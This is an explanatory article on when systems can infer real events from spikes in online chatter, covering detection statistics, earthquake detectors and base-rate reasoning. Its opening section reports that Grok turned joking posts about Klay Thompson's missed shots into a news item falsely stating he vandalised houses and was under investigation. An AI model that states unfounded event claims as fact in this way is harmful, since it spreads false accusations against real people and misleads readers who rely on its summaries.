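# When should an AI system infer real-world events from spikes in online chatter?

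## What does it mean to infer an event from a spike?

Many computer systems try to infer real-world events from chatter, the stream of public posts, searches and news items. The baseline is the amount of chatter expected when nothing unusual has happened, and a spike is a rise above the baseline that is larger than chance variation would explain. Sometimes an earthquake or an outbreak causes a spike before there is any official notice, but sometimes people are only joking or sharing the same post. A system that goes from a spike to a statement that something has happened in the world makes an event claim, and it is hard to know when the evidence supports that step.

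A well-documented failure dates from 16 April 2024, when the Golden State Warriors basketball team lost to the Sacramento Kings and went out of contention for the playoffs. Klay Thompson, one of the Warriors' longest-serving stars, missed all ten of his shots. It was his first game without a point since his rookie season, according to NBC Sports Bay Area's *Klay goes scoreless for first time since rookie year*. A bad miss is called a "brick" in basketball slang, and satire accounts on X, formerly Twitter, jokingly "reported" Thompson for vandalism (Sportskeeda, 2024). *Twitter's AI-powered 'Trending' Tab Thinks Warriors Player Klay Thompson Went On Literal* (Downer, 2024) reproduced one much-copied post, whose writer posed as a victim and claimed, "My house was vandalized by bricks". The post said that the window was gone, the sheriff had come quickly, and the culprit was Klay Thompson.

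X had just begun testing news summaries from its chatbot, Grok. Gizmodo's *The Most Embarrassing Blunders From Elon Musk’s Attempt at AI-Generated News* reports that these replaced the old list of trending topics for paying users, and that Grok generated a headline and a one-paragraph explanation from the latest posts. After the game, Grok produced an item saying that Thompson had been accused of vandalizing several houses in Sacramento. According to the item, which is preserved in Engadget's *X’s AI bot is so dumb it can’t tell the difference*, bricks had shattered windows, authorities were investigating, nobody was hurt, Thompson had made no statement and the motive was unclear. The item ranked fifth among X's trending stories when Engadget wrote about it.

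The Decoder's *Elon Musk's Grok AI chatbot turns viral X jokes into fake news* (2024) lists the broken windows and the investigation among the details that Grok made up. But the copied post already mentioned a missing window and a visit from the police, so those two details probably came from the joke. The "multiple houses" may have come from it too, because the post was in the first person and a program could mistake each pasted copy for a report from a different householder. The joke did not mention the lack of injuries or the unclear motive, which are stock phrases in crime reporting. Engadget attributed the error to slang taken literally, while Downer attributed it to the slang together with the volume of copied posts. Both explanations are inferences from the output, but Downer's fits the wording of the item better.

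Beneath the story, X warned that Grok can make mistakes and that readers should verify its outputs. Fans responded by sarcastically confirming the story. Downer found it still up after numerous posts had pointed out the error. OECD's *Grok AI Spreads False Vandalism Accusation Against NBA Star Klay Thompson* (2024), an AI-written entry in a public incident monitor, classifies the case as reputational harm but notes that the underlying article reported no real-world harm. The same mistake about a private person would have been more serious. A current model would very likely know that a "brick" is a badly missed shot. But the slang only triggered the error, and the process that turned a joke into a news item is still in use.

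### From event to claim

The path from an event to an inference has seven steps: something happens, people notice, some of them post, the platform shows or hides their posts, a program counts the posts it can reach, an alert fires, and a system states that an event has occurred. An error in any step can make the system miss a real event, and an error in most of them can make it report one that didn't happen.

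The height of a spike depends on the number of witnesses at least as much as on the size of the event. A warehouse fire at four in the morning produces few posts because nearly everyone nearby is asleep, while the same fire at noon beside a motorway would produce thousands. People also post about events that have not happened. In April 2024, Grok generated a headline about an Iranian missile attack on Tel Aviv when no such attack was under way. The Decoder reported that the headline apparently came from users' speculation about a possible attack.

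Only some of the people who notice an event post about it. Someone who is running from a fire, fears the authorities or has no phone reception may not. Many people who were nowhere near the event also post about it, because they have seen the news or want to make a joke. Contamination is chatter that the event itself did not cause, including news reaction, jokes, copies, hoaxes and machine-made posts. In the Thompson case, the whole stream was contamination as far as vandalism was concerned.

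The platform then affects how much chatter is measured. Its ranking software shows lively posts to more readers, some of whom copy them, and its moderators remove other posts. The company may also redesign its search box or change what outside programs can collect. A change in the platform or its users that breaks the past link between chatter and events is called drift. Drift is one suspected cause of the failure of Google Flu Trends, which estimated influenza from searches. A program that receives only the final number can't distinguish a doubling caused by real-world events from one caused by changes to the website.

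Counting posts introduces its own errors. A count of posts containing the word "fire" includes posts about dismissals and song lyrics. A post's location may be the town in the user's profile, hundreds of miles from the user. If the baseline ignores public holidays, a holiday spike looks like an emergency. The detector issues an automatic notice, called an alert, when the count crosses a threshold. With a low threshold, noise triggers alerts, but raising it can make the detector miss a fire in a small town, where even a large share of the residents writes few posts.

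An alert contains only a topic, a place, a time and a count. A person or a program has to turn these into a claim about the world, and the Thompson case failed worst at this last step. The earlier steps may have worked well, since many people really were posting about Thompson and bricks.

A published claim can also add to the chatter it was inferred from, because people post about it. Once the fans had started pretending to verify the vandalism story, a program that counted posts about it would have found growing support, even though the story itself had caused all of the growth.

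### Three statements

At the end of the chain three different statements are available, and it is easy to slide from one to the next:

1. Chatter has risen.
2. Something has caused the rise.
3. This particular event has happened.

The first statement is about the stream, and a correct count and a fair baseline are enough to support it. The second adds that the rise is too large for chance, so many people must have been responding to the same thing. It doesn't specify what that was, which might be a fire, a television drama about a fire, or a change in how the platform ranks posts.

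The third picks out one cause and rules out the rest, which takes evidence that would look different if a rival explanation were true. If a brick-throwing spree and a joke about one would both fill the stream with posts about bricks, more of those posts don't help tell them apart. A police log would help, as would a photograph of a particular street that someone can check.

On the night of 16 April, the first two statements were true and the third was false. A real event had caused the spike, and Grok's item had the right man, city and night. Checking only whether anything had happened to Klay Thompson would not have caught the error.

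The item included hedges such as "alleged" vandalism and references to accusations, and strictly speaking, many accounts had accused him. But crime reporters use those words to leave open who committed an established crime, and here there was no crime. The item also stated flatly that authorities were investigating, which was a separate claim about an event, based only on the joke. A defensible item would have stopped at the second statement, that posts linking Thompson with bricks had risen sharply since the previous night's game, in which he missed every shot. That would have been accurate, and more useful to anyone wondering why bricks were trending.

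### The basic terms

How much to believe an alert depends on several quantities that people often don't distinguish in everyday speech. Suppose a detector watches a group of cities for large fires, and each check covers one city for one hour. The invented figures below cover 1,000 checks.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| No fire | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

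The base rate is how often the event occurs in the places and periods the system watches, here 20 in 1,000, or 2%. Sensitivity is the share of real events that the system detects, here 18 of 20, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of event-free checks that produce an alert, here 49 of 980, or 5%.

The person who receives an alert wants to know how likely it is to be real, which none of these figures gives. That probability is the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alerts that turn out to be real events. Here it is 18 of 67, or about 27%. The detector catches 90% of fires, but nearly three in four of its alerts are false.

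PPV can't be interpreted without knowing its denominator. Suppose an editor reads the 67 alerts and discards 37 that are plainly about songs and football. The remaining 30 are signals, meaning alerts that look on a first reading as if they may reflect a relevant event. If all 18 real fires are among them, the PPV is 60% when calculated over signals but still 27% over all alerts. A vendor could honestly quote either figure, and a buyer who didn't ask which it was could be badly misled.

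The likelihood ratio measures the strength of a piece of evidence. It is how many times more probable the evidence is if the event happened than if it did not. An alert comes in 90% of checks when there is a fire and 5% when there is not, so its likelihood ratio is 18, which makes it fairly strong evidence. A post that is equally probable either way has a ratio of 1 and should not change anyone's opinion about whether the event happened.

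A verified event is one confirmed by an official source or by other evidence that does not depend on the chatter, such as the fire brigade's log. The table requires knowing whether an event really occurred in each of the 1,000 checks. In practice, we have to count verified events instead, which leaves out real events such as a fire that nobody logged. An unconfirmed signal may be false, or it may have come before the confirmation.

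A system is well calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so about 70% of the claims it makes at 70% should prove true. A system that assigned 27% to every alert in the table would be well calibrated. If it instead assigned 90%, using the detector's sensitivity in place of its PPV, it would be far too confident, even though the detector's performance was unchanged.

### Who relies on such inferences

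Public health has the most developed practice of inferring events from online chatter. The World Health Organization (WHO) has a mandate under the International Health Regulations to detect and assess health threats, and its teams scan online sources for early signs. WHO's *Weekly Epidemiological Record* (2026) reports that they screened about 666,000 "raw signals" in the week of 15–21 June 2026. Of these, 36 met the threshold for further assessment, 33 remained after duplicates were removed, and staff escalated 23 for operational attention. The list included measles, cholera, a missing radioactive source and a mass death of seals. WHO verified four new events that week.

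WHO uses the word "signal" more broadly than the definition above does. Its raw signals are mostly unsifted chatter, and the few dozen that reach assessment are closer to signals in the narrow sense. In the week of 17–23 August, WHO screened 604,275 items, categorized 31 (roughly one in 19,500), and verified two new events. The week of 29 June had brought more items, about 672,000, but WHO categorized only 14 and also verified two events, so volume was a poor guide to how much was going on. Dividing verified events by escalated signals would not give a PPV, because an event verified one week may have begun as a signal in an earlier one.

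National agencies do similar work, many of them with the same tool. By the end of 2025, 120 countries and 30 organizations and networks were using the monitoring system described in WHO's *Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources*. Paolo Tizzani of the World Organisation for Animal Health credits information found through it with roughly 10 to 15% of all official reports of exceptional animal health events. His figure comes from a testimonial on the system's own page and should be treated with some caution, but even half that share would be a substantial contribution from open sources. After detection, WHO carries out an initial risk assessment for every verified event. According to WHO's *Alert and response* (2026), it then informs governments through a secure site and everyone else through public bulletins.

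Seismologists use bursts of posts from people who have just felt the ground shake. These posts can arrive before instrument readings have been processed into a location and magnitude. Newsrooms scan public posts for the first reports of crashes, fires and shootings. In both fields, a specialist usually sees the alert before the public does and can check it by calling someone or looking at a seismograph.

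The newest users are AI agents that watch sources on behalf of one person. Google announced its information agents in 2026 and was rolling them out to AI Ultra subscribers by June (9to5Google, 2026). They search blogs, news sites, social posts, and live finance, shopping and sports data around the clock for changes relevant to a user's question. OpenAI's Dots can review a user's connected apps and run scheduled checks between conversations, within a read-only limit (Southern, 2026, *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking*). The two products differ in their tasks, sources and controls, but both keep working after the initial request (Southern, 2026, *When A Search Query Becomes A Standing Instruction*).

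In one of Google's examples, the agent tells a user hunting for an apartment about new listings that meet her requirements. A false alarm there wastes a few minutes. The same agent could just as easily watch for an accident at a factory or unrest in a city where the user has family. The user receives what Google calls a "synthesized update" that no epidemiologist or news editor has checked, so its wording alone determines whether she learns that an explosion has happened or only that people are talking about one.

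## How is a spike detected, and why does the method work for earthquakes?

Any system that reports spikes needs a rule for how many posts count as a spike. The simplest rules compare today's count with those of the past few days. The free program *episomer*, from the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control (ECDC), applies such a rule to Bluesky, a social network similar to X. It searches for posts about a topic such as measles, uses the text to work out which place each post is about, and counts the posts for each topic and place in 24-hour blocks. When a count exceeds a threshold based on recent days, the program emails an alert with the count, the threshold and the most frequent words, and a person then investigates.

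### The moving baseline

The rule is an extended version of EARS, the Early Aberration Reporting System, an algorithm for disease surveillance. Its baseline is the mean count of the previous seven days, which moves forward as the days pass. The mean isn't enough on its own. Forty posts would be unremarkable for a topic that often jumps between 5 and 50, and startling for one that has stayed near 20. The rule therefore also uses the standard deviation, s, which measures how far the counts typically stray from their mean. An alert goes out when today's count exceeds this limit:

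limit = mean + z × s

The number z sets how strict the rule is. ECDC's default false positive rate of 2.5% corresponds to a z of 1.96, because 2.5% of values in a normal distribution are more than 1.96 standard deviations above the mean.

Suppose the last seven daily counts were 20, 24, 18, 22, 26, 19 and 25. Their mean is 22, and the squared differences from the mean add up to 58. Dividing 58 by 6 (one fewer than the number of days) and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of about 3.11. The limit is 22 + 1.96 × 3.11, or about 28.1, so 29 posts would set off an alert but 28 would not.

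That limit is a little too low. It treats 22 and 3.11 as the true long-run values, when they are only estimates from one week, and another week would have given different ones. The manual for episomer gives a corrected version:

limit = mean + t × s × √(1 + 1/7)

Here t comes from Student's t distribution, which allows for a standard deviation estimated from few observations, and the square root allows for the uncertainty in the mean. With seven days, t is 2.447 and the limit becomes 30.1, so a count of 29 no longer causes an alert.

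Two posts may seem a trivial difference. But if the counts really are independent and normally distributed, the simple limit produces a false alert on about 5.8% of ordinary days instead of the intended 2.5%. For one topic in one place, that means a false alert every 17 days or so instead of every 40. (By default, ECDC also tightens the limit when the program checks many countries at once, since every extra check is another chance of a false alert.)

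A past spike can hide a later one by raising the limit. Suppose the fifth count had been 80 instead of 26, perhaps because of a real outbreak. The mean would rise to 29.7 and the standard deviation to 22.3, putting the corrected limit at 88, so a second burst of 80 posts would not trigger an alert. ECDC's program reduces this effect by down-weighting unusual days. It measures how far each past day lies from the mean, in units of a spread calculated without that day. Days below a cut-off keep their full weight, while a day above it gets a weight of (cut-off ÷ distance)⁴. The day with 80 posts has a distance of 19.4, so with a cut-off of 2.57 its weight is (2.57 ÷ 19.4)⁴, or about 0.0003, and the limit falls back to about 29. On ECDC's own data for Ebola posts, down-weighting produced three alerts that the plain limit did not, but this is an improvement only if those alerts corresponded to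 real events.

Down-weighting can go wrong when posting follows a weekly rhythm. If a topic draws between 18 and 22 posts on most days but 40 every Monday, the program treats last Monday as an outlier and sets a limit of about 24, so it raises an alert every Monday. To avoid this, the program can instead build the baseline from the same weekday in earlier weeks. But that baseline reaches back about two months, so it adapts slowly when the platform gains or loses users.

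Neither adjustment helps with a slow rise. Suppose posts about a stomach illness increase by ten a day for a week, from 20 to 80. The mean is 50 and the standard deviation 21.6. The next day brings 90 posts, more than four times the first day's count, but no alert goes out because the simple limit is 92.3 and the corrected one 106.5. A straight-line climb never crosses either limit, however steep it is, because it raises the mean and the standard deviation along with the count. Real counts vary around the trend, so an actual climb might trigger an alert by chance, but a moving baseline is poorly suited to detecting gradual growth.

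### Adding up small rises

The cumulative-sum method, or CUSUM, is better at this. The statistician E. S. Page devised it in the 1950s for inspecting factory output. Instead of judging each day separately, it keeps a running total of the excess over a fixed expected count:

total today = max(0, total yesterday + count − expected count − allowance)

The allowance is a small amount that the method subtracts each day so that ordinary fluctuations don't add up. The total never falls below zero, and the method sends an alert when the total passes a threshold.

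CUSUM commonly uses an allowance of half a standard deviation and a threshold of four standard deviations. With an expected count of 22 and a standard deviation rounded to 3, these are 1.5 and 12. If chatter rises to 27 posts a day and stays there, the moving baseline gives no alert on the first day, because 27 is below its alert level of 30.1, and afterwards the baseline rises to meet the new level. CUSUM adds 3.5 to its total each day and gives an alert on the fourth day, when the total reaches 14. If chatter instead climbs by one post a day from 22, CUSUM gives an alert on the sixth day.

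Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but delays detection. If counts are independent and normally distributed, a threshold of four standard deviations gives a false alarm about once every 340 days and detects a lasting rise of one standard deviation in about eight days, on average. A threshold of five gives a false alarm about once every 930 days but takes about ten days to detect the same rise. Waiting two more days to get fewer false alarms is worthwhile for a slow outbreak but useless for an earthquake.

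CUSUM also relies on a fixed expected count, so it is vulnerable to drift. If the platform permanently gains users, the total keeps climbing and the alarm keeps sounding until someone resets the expected count. A moving baseline adjusts to the same change within about a week. The choice between the two depends on whether a lasting rise in posts is more likely to come from real-world events or from changes to the platform.

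### The earthquake detector

Earthquakes call for a rule that works in seconds. Earle, Bowden and Guy (2011), in *Twitter earthquake detection*, built one for the US Geological Survey (USGS), borrowing a formula that seismologists use to find the arrival of a tremor in an instrument's trace. It compares two averages. The short-term average (STA) is the number of matching tweets per minute over the latest minute, and the long-term average (LTA) is the same rate over the hour before that:

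C(t) = STA / (m × LTA + b)

The detector issues an alert when C(t) exceeds 1, which happens when the latest minute's tweet rate is more than m times the previous hour's rate plus b. The constant b matters most when few people are posting about earthquakes. Without it, a single tweet after an hour with none would count as an infinite rise. With m = 4 and b = 10, if the previous hour averaged one matching tweet a minute, an alert requires more than 14 in the latest minute. If it averaged 50 a minute after a big earthquake, an alert requires more than 210. This higher threshold prevents a string of false alerts from people discussing the first shock, but it could also make the detector miss an aftershock. After an alert, C(t) must fall to 0.25 before the detector can issue another.

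The detector collected tweets containing "earthquake" or one of four equivalents, such as "terremoto" and "gempa". Earle and colleagues then discarded every tweet that contained a link, an "RT" (which marks a copied tweet) or an "@" (which marks a reply). People who post links have usually read the news, and people who copy or reply are often far from the shaking. The filter also removes some witnesses' tweets, such as one that tags a friend to ask whether she felt the earthquake. But the detector needs only enough witnesses to cross the threshold, so the filter can remove many of their tweets and still help if it removes even more second-hand ones.

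This design can miss a major earthquake. The detector missed the Samoa earthquake of September 2009, which caused a deadly tsunami, though it detected one elsewhere of only magnitude 2.0. No immediate tweets came from Samoa, and chatter elsewhere grew gradually as the news spread, which raised the long-term average along with the short-term one. Earle and colleagues count this as the preferred result because they wanted to detect eyewitness reports, not reactions to the news. That is reasonable for an agency with seismometers, but a system with no other source would have missed one of the year's deadliest earthquakes.

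To test the detector, they first ran it at very low thresholds and labelled each alert by hand. An alert was "verified" if a seismic catalogue listed an earthquake that people in the area could plausibly have felt and the tweets read like reactions to shaking. It was "possible" if the tweets fitted and clustered together but no catalogue listed an earthquake, and "false" if they were clearly about something else. Three settings gave these results:

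| Setting | m | b | Verified | Possible | False | Verified share of alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 2 | 5 | 61 | 10 | 75 | 42% |
| Moderate | 4 | 10 | 48 | 3 | 2 | 91% |
| Conservative | 19 | 9 | 18 | 1 | 0 | 95% |

The last column is the PPV over all alerts, assuming none of the possible earthquakes was real. Moving from the sensitive to the moderate setting removed 73 of the 75 false alerts and lost 13 of the 61 verified earthquakes, which looks well worthwhile. Moving to the conservative setting removed the last two false alerts but lost another 30 earthquakes. The conservative setting also issued only 19 alerts, too few to show that its false alert rate is very low. A detector whose alerts were false 15% of the time would have about a one-in-twenty chance of issuing 19 alerts with no false ones.

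Both false alerts at the moderate setting came from California. On 15 October 2009, people tweeted about the Great California ShakeOut, a mass earthquake drill. On 12 September, many people tweeted that the sonic boom from a landing space shuttle was not an earthquake, and the detector counted these tweets because they contained the word "earthquake". A single real event caused each spike, but it wasn't an earthquake, and anyone who read a few of the tweets would have known that.

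Earle and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in their test. They chose the settings by searching for combinations with a high ratio of verified to false alerts, and then reported the results on the same tweets. Settings chosen this way partly fit chance patterns in the data and usually do worse on new data. The paper is also inconsistent about the length of the test. The abstract gives it as five months, but the data section runs from August to the end of November 2009, which is four. At the moderate setting, the method detected about ten verified earthquakes a month if the test lasted five months, or about twelve if it lasted four.

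Live operation provided a better check. Earle, Guy and colleagues (2014), in *Feasibility of Twitter Based Earthquake Characterization From Analysis of 32 Million Tweets*, reported that the detector had been running for over two years, was finding two or three felt earthquakes a day, and had a false detection rate of 9%. The 2009 rate was 4% (2 false alerts in 53), or 9% (5 in 53) if every unconfirmed alert counts as false. If the live figure also counts unconfirmed alerts as false, the two rates match, so there is little sign that tuning and testing on the same tweets made the 2009 results badly misleading.

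The 9% is presumably the share of alerts that are false, which is different from a false positive rate. With two or three real earthquakes a day, that means about one false alert every four days. A day contains 720 two-minute windows, so the chance of a false alert is about 1 in 2,900 per window.

The USGS catalogue lists 5,175 earthquakes for the period of the original test, and the detector found 48 of them, or less than 1%. *A framework for detecting unfolding emergencies using humans as sensors*, which describes a rival system, treats this as a poor result and attributes its own system's better performance to trained classifiers and a different burst detector. Better filters may well help, but most of the 5,175 earthquakes were too small or too remote for anyone to feel, so no program could find them in tweets. The detection rate should be measured against earthquakes that people felt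 in places where they used Twitter, but Earle and colleagues had no count of these. The detector certainly missed some of them, because more than 48 earthquakes drew responses to the USGS's online questionnaire, "Did You Feel It?", although 11 of the 48 it found drew no responses.

Speed was the detector's main advantage. About 75% of its detections came within two minutes of the earthquake. The USGS took between two and 20 minutes to publish a location and magnitude, depending on how many seismic instruments were nearby. When the magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck Japan in 2011, the agency's first seismic detection came after 3.8 minutes. By then, people all over Honshu, Japan's main island, were tweeting about an earthquake. The tweets gave no magnitude and only a rough location, but they showed that many people had felt it.

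### Treating people as sensors

Sakaki, Okazaki and Matsuo (2010), in *Earthquake Shakes Twitter Users*, took a different approach in Japan, which had many earthquakes and many Twitter users. Their system searched every three seconds for tweets containing the words for "earthquake" or "shaking". A classifier trained on 597 real reports then tried to separate tweets by people feeling a tremor from tweets about other things, such as attending an earthquake conference or shaking hands with a boss. A tweet's length and the position of the keyword were among the most useful clues, apparently because startled people write very little. About 35% of the tweets the classifier accepted were still not earthquake reports.

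To turn tweets into a probability, Sakaki and colleagues regarded each user as a sensor that is wrong 35% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that n accepted tweets are all wrong is then 0.35ⁿ, which gives:

probability of an earthquake = 1 − 0.35ⁿ

One tweet gives a 65% probability of an earthquake, two give 88%, and three give 95.7%, which passes the system's 95% threshold. Ten give more than 99.99%. The full model also accounts for the decline in reports over time. The formula has no separate term for the base rate, so three tweets give the same probability in a region that never has earthquakes as in one that has them weekly.

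The assumption of independence matters even more. If nine people copy one mistaken tweet, the formula still gives more than 99.99%, even though there is only one independent report. Sakaki and colleagues checked whether users tweeted about an event soon after someone they followed had. They found very little of this for earthquakes and typhoons but a great deal for the release of a new Nintendo game. The assumption was therefore fair for earthquakes in 2009. For the game, a few people's enthusiasm would have been enough for the formula to give near-certainty, and copied hoaxes or machine-written posts would have the same effect.

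Over two months the system detected 24 of the 25 earthquakes that reached level 3 or more on Japan's intensity scale, which measures how strongly the ground shakes at a given place. Most people indoors feel a level 3 earthquake. The system detected 70 of the 78 earthquakes that reached level 2 or more. It sent most of its warning emails within a minute, while the official announcement on television took six minutes on average. One earthquake in the sea channel between Kyushu and Shikoku drew only three tweets in ten minutes, and the system still sent an email 34 seconds after the earthquake struck.

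Sakaki and colleagues do not report how many emails the system sent when there had been no earthquake. Their results therefore give its sensitivity but not its PPV, and a system that sent an email every minute would also have caught all 25 earthquakes. The wording of the emails is also a problem, because the sample in the paper states that the system has "just detected an earthquake" around Chiba, without expressing any doubt about the event or the location. The tweets were much better evidence that an earthquake had happened than of where it had happened. The best location method had an average error of about three degrees of latitude and longitude, or roughly 300 km, and earthquakes under the sea were even harder to locate.

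### What seismologists use now

The European-Mediterranean Seismological Centre (EMSC) detects earthquakes mainly from people looking for information. Bossu (2022) reports in *Citizen Seismology and its Contribution to Seismic Risk Reduction* that EMSC has monitored surges in visits to its website since 2006, added the USGS's tweet detections in 2014, and has counted launches of its phone app, LastQuake, since 2016. The app gives accurate locations, unlike tweets. Bossu, Landès and colleagues report in *Real-time monitoring of global seismicity* that these detections typically come 10 to 90 seconds after an earthquake, usually before seismic detections. EMSC's *The LastQuake system* says a surge suggests that a seismic event has "probably" occurred, which is a better claim about the event than the one in the Japanese email.

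Crowd detections are most useful when combined with instrument data. MIT Technology Review's *Crowdsourced reports could save lives when the next earthquake hits* (2019) describes a test on earthquakes from 2016 and 2017 in which crowd detections were 85% accurate alone and 97% accurate with seismic data. The combined method located about half the earthquakes in under two minutes, a minute sooner than instruments alone. *Tweet Earthquake Dispatch* notes that the USGS's tweet detector sometimes found earthquakes that the agency's automatic processing had missed, and USGS's *Crowd-Sourced Earthquake Detections Integrated into Seismic Processing Completed* describes the goal of feeding such detections directly into instrument-based processing.

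The largest new system, run by Google, detects shaking with the motion sensor that rotates an Android phone's screen, and doesn't use chatter. If a phone that is lying still picks up the first, faster waves of an earthquake, it sends a message with its approximate location to a server, which checks for the same pattern in many other phones. Rumours can't set the sensor off, and the system doesn't have to wait for people to post. *Android Earthquake Alerts* (Stogaitis, 2025) reports more than 18,000 detected earthquakes and public warnings for over 2,000 of them. *Performance and User Response of Android's Smartphone-Based Alerts* (Stogaitis, Cho and colleagues, 2026) reports that detection took 5.31 seconds during a magnitude 6.2 earthquake in Turkey in April 2025, and that precision (another name for PPV) was 99%. The precision figure describes a single earthquake, so its denominator is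 presumably people or places warned, and it can't be compared with the tweet detector's 91%, which counts separate alerts. More recently, phones sounded the alarm before two powerful earthquakes in Venezuela (Harvard EPS, 2026).

### Why earthquakes suit the method

Such crude detectors work because thousands of people feel an earthquake within seconds of one another, and each of them learns of it directly instead of from someone else's post. Without an earthquake, so many people are unlikely to write the same word in the same minute. The live figures from 2014 show roughly how strong this evidence is. If the detector caught half of the earthquakes that Twitter users felt, which is a guess, an alert was about 1,400 times more likely in the two minutes after one than in an ordinary two minutes. This likelihood ratio was 18 for the invented fire detector.

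Earthquakes are also easier to detect because witnesses all start posting at once, while chatter about news builds up over minutes or hours as the news spreads. A program can use this difference to separate witnesses from commentators without interpreting what they write. Robert Steed, a programmer at EMSC, told MIT Technology Review that an earthquake gives "an effective and fairly clean signal" because it happens at a fixed point in time.

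These advantages can fail even for earthquakes. In February 2017, EMSC detected a surge of visitors from the Punjab region of India, although instruments had recorded no earthquake nearby. In *When Punjab cried wolf*, Martin, Bossu and colleagues (2021) traced the surge to a rumour. *A social bot in support of crisis communication* (2023), EMSC's account of ten years of its Twitter service, adds that the visitors were reacting to a prediction of an earthquake that never came. The surge looked like one caused by witnesses, but the visitors were all responding to the same rumour.

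People can also perceive something directly and be wrong about what it was. EMSC's system has picked up sonic booms and, in February 2020, a meteor over Zagreb. In June 2024, people on Corsica, Elba and the Italian coast reported shaking when another meteor entered the atmosphere, and low-frequency sound detectors in Italy recorded it. In each case, many people independently noticed a real event at the same moment, so their reports were excellent evidence that something had shaken the windows but much weaker evidence that it was an earthquake.

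The size of the spike also doesn't reveal the size of the earthquake. LastQuake was extremely popular in Croatia after a damaging earthquake there in 2020, and an aftershock of magnitude 1.4 drew at least 4,800 reports from people who had felt it. Outside Croatia, the smallest earthquake to draw that many had a magnitude of 4.8.

Seismic instruments usually confirm or refute a detection within minutes, which limits how long a mistake can last. They also made the detector possible, because Earle and colleagues needed a catalogue of known earthquakes to label their alerts. This check fails where instruments are sparse. In 2018, more than 100 widely felt aftershocks shook Mayotte, an island between Mozambique and Madagascar, and the seismic network there was too thin to locate most of them. EMSC's software was set to treat any crowd detection without seismic confirmation after 15 minutes as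 false and delete it. Islanders saw the record of shaking they had just felt disappear, which fed rumours and conspiracy theories. EMSC now publishes a map of the shaking as soon as consistent witness reports support a detection, even if no instrument has recorded anything.

Seismic instruments can also cause false alarms. On 4 December 2025, the USGS's ShakeAlert system warned people of a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada, that never happened. The software had misread data from five stations as an earthquake. USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026) attributes three of the false readings to malfunctioning communications between Reno and the processing centres, a fourth to a broken seismometer and the fifth to local noise. Because the first three readings shared a cause, they were not independent evidence of an earthquake, just as three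 copies of the same tweet are not independent reports.

### Slow, rare and hidden events

An outbreak of disease meets few of these conditions. People fall ill over days or weeks, their symptoms fit many illnesses, and each person knows only about their own case. Posts can increase so slowly that a moving baseline absorbs the rise and news coverage overtakes it, and confirmation may have to wait for a laboratory. Some outbreaks are more like earthquakes, though. If 60 wedding guests fall ill on the same night, the onset is sharp and the guests have a fair idea of the cause, so their posts would be much better evidence than a gradual increase in complaints about coughs.

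A detector for rare events is hard to tune and test. If a dam burst above a town, thousands of people would see it at once, and a spike might be excellent evidence. But Earle and colleagues could use dozens of earthquakes from a single autumn to choose m and b, and nobody has dozens of comparable dam failures from the age of social media. The builder of a dam-burst detector would have to tune it on something similar, such as flash floods, and hope that people post about both in the same way. The builder could count false alerts fairly easily, but would have to guess at the detector's sensitivity for years.

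The method works worst for hidden events, such as the theft of a company's customer records or a slow leak of solvent into groundwater. Nobody feels these events happen, so people usually start posting when somebody announces the discovery, perhaps months later. A detector would find a sharp spike of reactions to the announcement and date the event to the wrong month.

Most earthquakes prompt no reports of shaking. EMSC published about 114,000 earthquakes in 2024 and received such reports for 2,736 of them, or 2.4%. If nobody could have felt an earthquake, silence has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is not evidence either way. But a real magnitude 5.9 earthquake where the Nevada alert placed it, on a weekday morning, would have shaken many people. If nine in ten such earthquakes caused a spike, silence would have a likelihood ratio of about 0.1 and would be substantial evidence against the alert.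 *USGS confirms false 5.9 quake reported in Nevada* (Phan, 2025) reports that the owner of a café in Dayton, the town at the centre of the supposed earthquake, said they hadn't felt anything.

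## Why are most alerts false even when the detector is good?

The silence in Dayton had a likelihood ratio of about 0.1, which measures how far it should move an estimate of the event's probability. Bayes' rule combines this ratio with the event's probability before the evidence to give the new estimate. If an event is rare enough, a detector that is right 99% of the time can send a hundred false alerts for every true one.

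Write E for the event, A for the alert, and P(E | A) for the probability of the event given the alert. The probability that both occur is P(A) × P(E | A), and it is also P(E) × P(A | E). Setting these equal and dividing by P(A) gives the usual form of the rule:

P(E | A) = P(E) × P(A | E) / P(A)

The same reasoning gives the probability that there was no event:

P(no E | A) = P(no E) × P(A | no E) / P(A)

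P(A) is awkward because it mixes true alerts with false ones, but it disappears when the first equation is divided by the second. On the left is the probability of the event divided by the probability of no event, which is the odds of the event after the alert. On the right are the odds before the alert, multiplied by sensitivity over false positive rate, which is the likelihood ratio:

odds after the alert = odds before the alert × likelihood ratio

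For the invented fire detector, the base rate of 2% means odds of 1 to 49. Multiplying by the likelihood ratio of 18 gives odds of 18 to 49, or 18 chances in 67, which rounds to the 27% in the table.

### A good detector and a rare event

Even a much better detector can give mostly false alerts when the event is much rarer. A detector with 99% sensitivity and a 1% false positive rate has a likelihood ratio of 99. If the event occurs in 1 of every 10,000 checks, the odds start at 1 to 9,999. An alert raises them to 99 to 9,999, or 1 to 101, so the chance that the event has happened is about 1%.

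In a million checks that include 100 events, the detector catches 99 of the events and produces 9,999 false alerts from the other 999,900 checks. An alert is strong evidence, since it makes an event about 98 times more probable than before, but the event was so improbable to begin with that its probability is still only about 1%.

Most people who hear "99% accurate" expect an answer near 99%. They are neglecting the starting probability, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) used these same numbers for a medical test and admitted that the answer had surprised him too. He then applied the argument to software that looks for break-ins on computer networks.

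Axelsson imagined a network that produced a million log records a day and suffered two intrusions, each leaving traces in about ten records. Only 2 records in 100,000 were therefore related to an intrusion. Even if a detector flagged all of them, a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 would make a third of its alarms false. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms would be real. Axelsson doubted that any detector could reach 1 in 100,000 and still catch at least half of the intrusions. He assumed these traffic figures, but false alarms would be a problem on any network where harmless records vastly outnumber hostile ones.

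He concluded that the false positive rate limits such a detector much more than the sensitivity does. In the worked case, raising the sensitivity from 99% to 100% increases the PPV only from 0.98% to 0.99%, while cutting the false positive rate from 1% to 0.1% increases it to 9%. A PPV of 50% requires a false positive rate of about 1 in 10,000, which is roughly the base rate.

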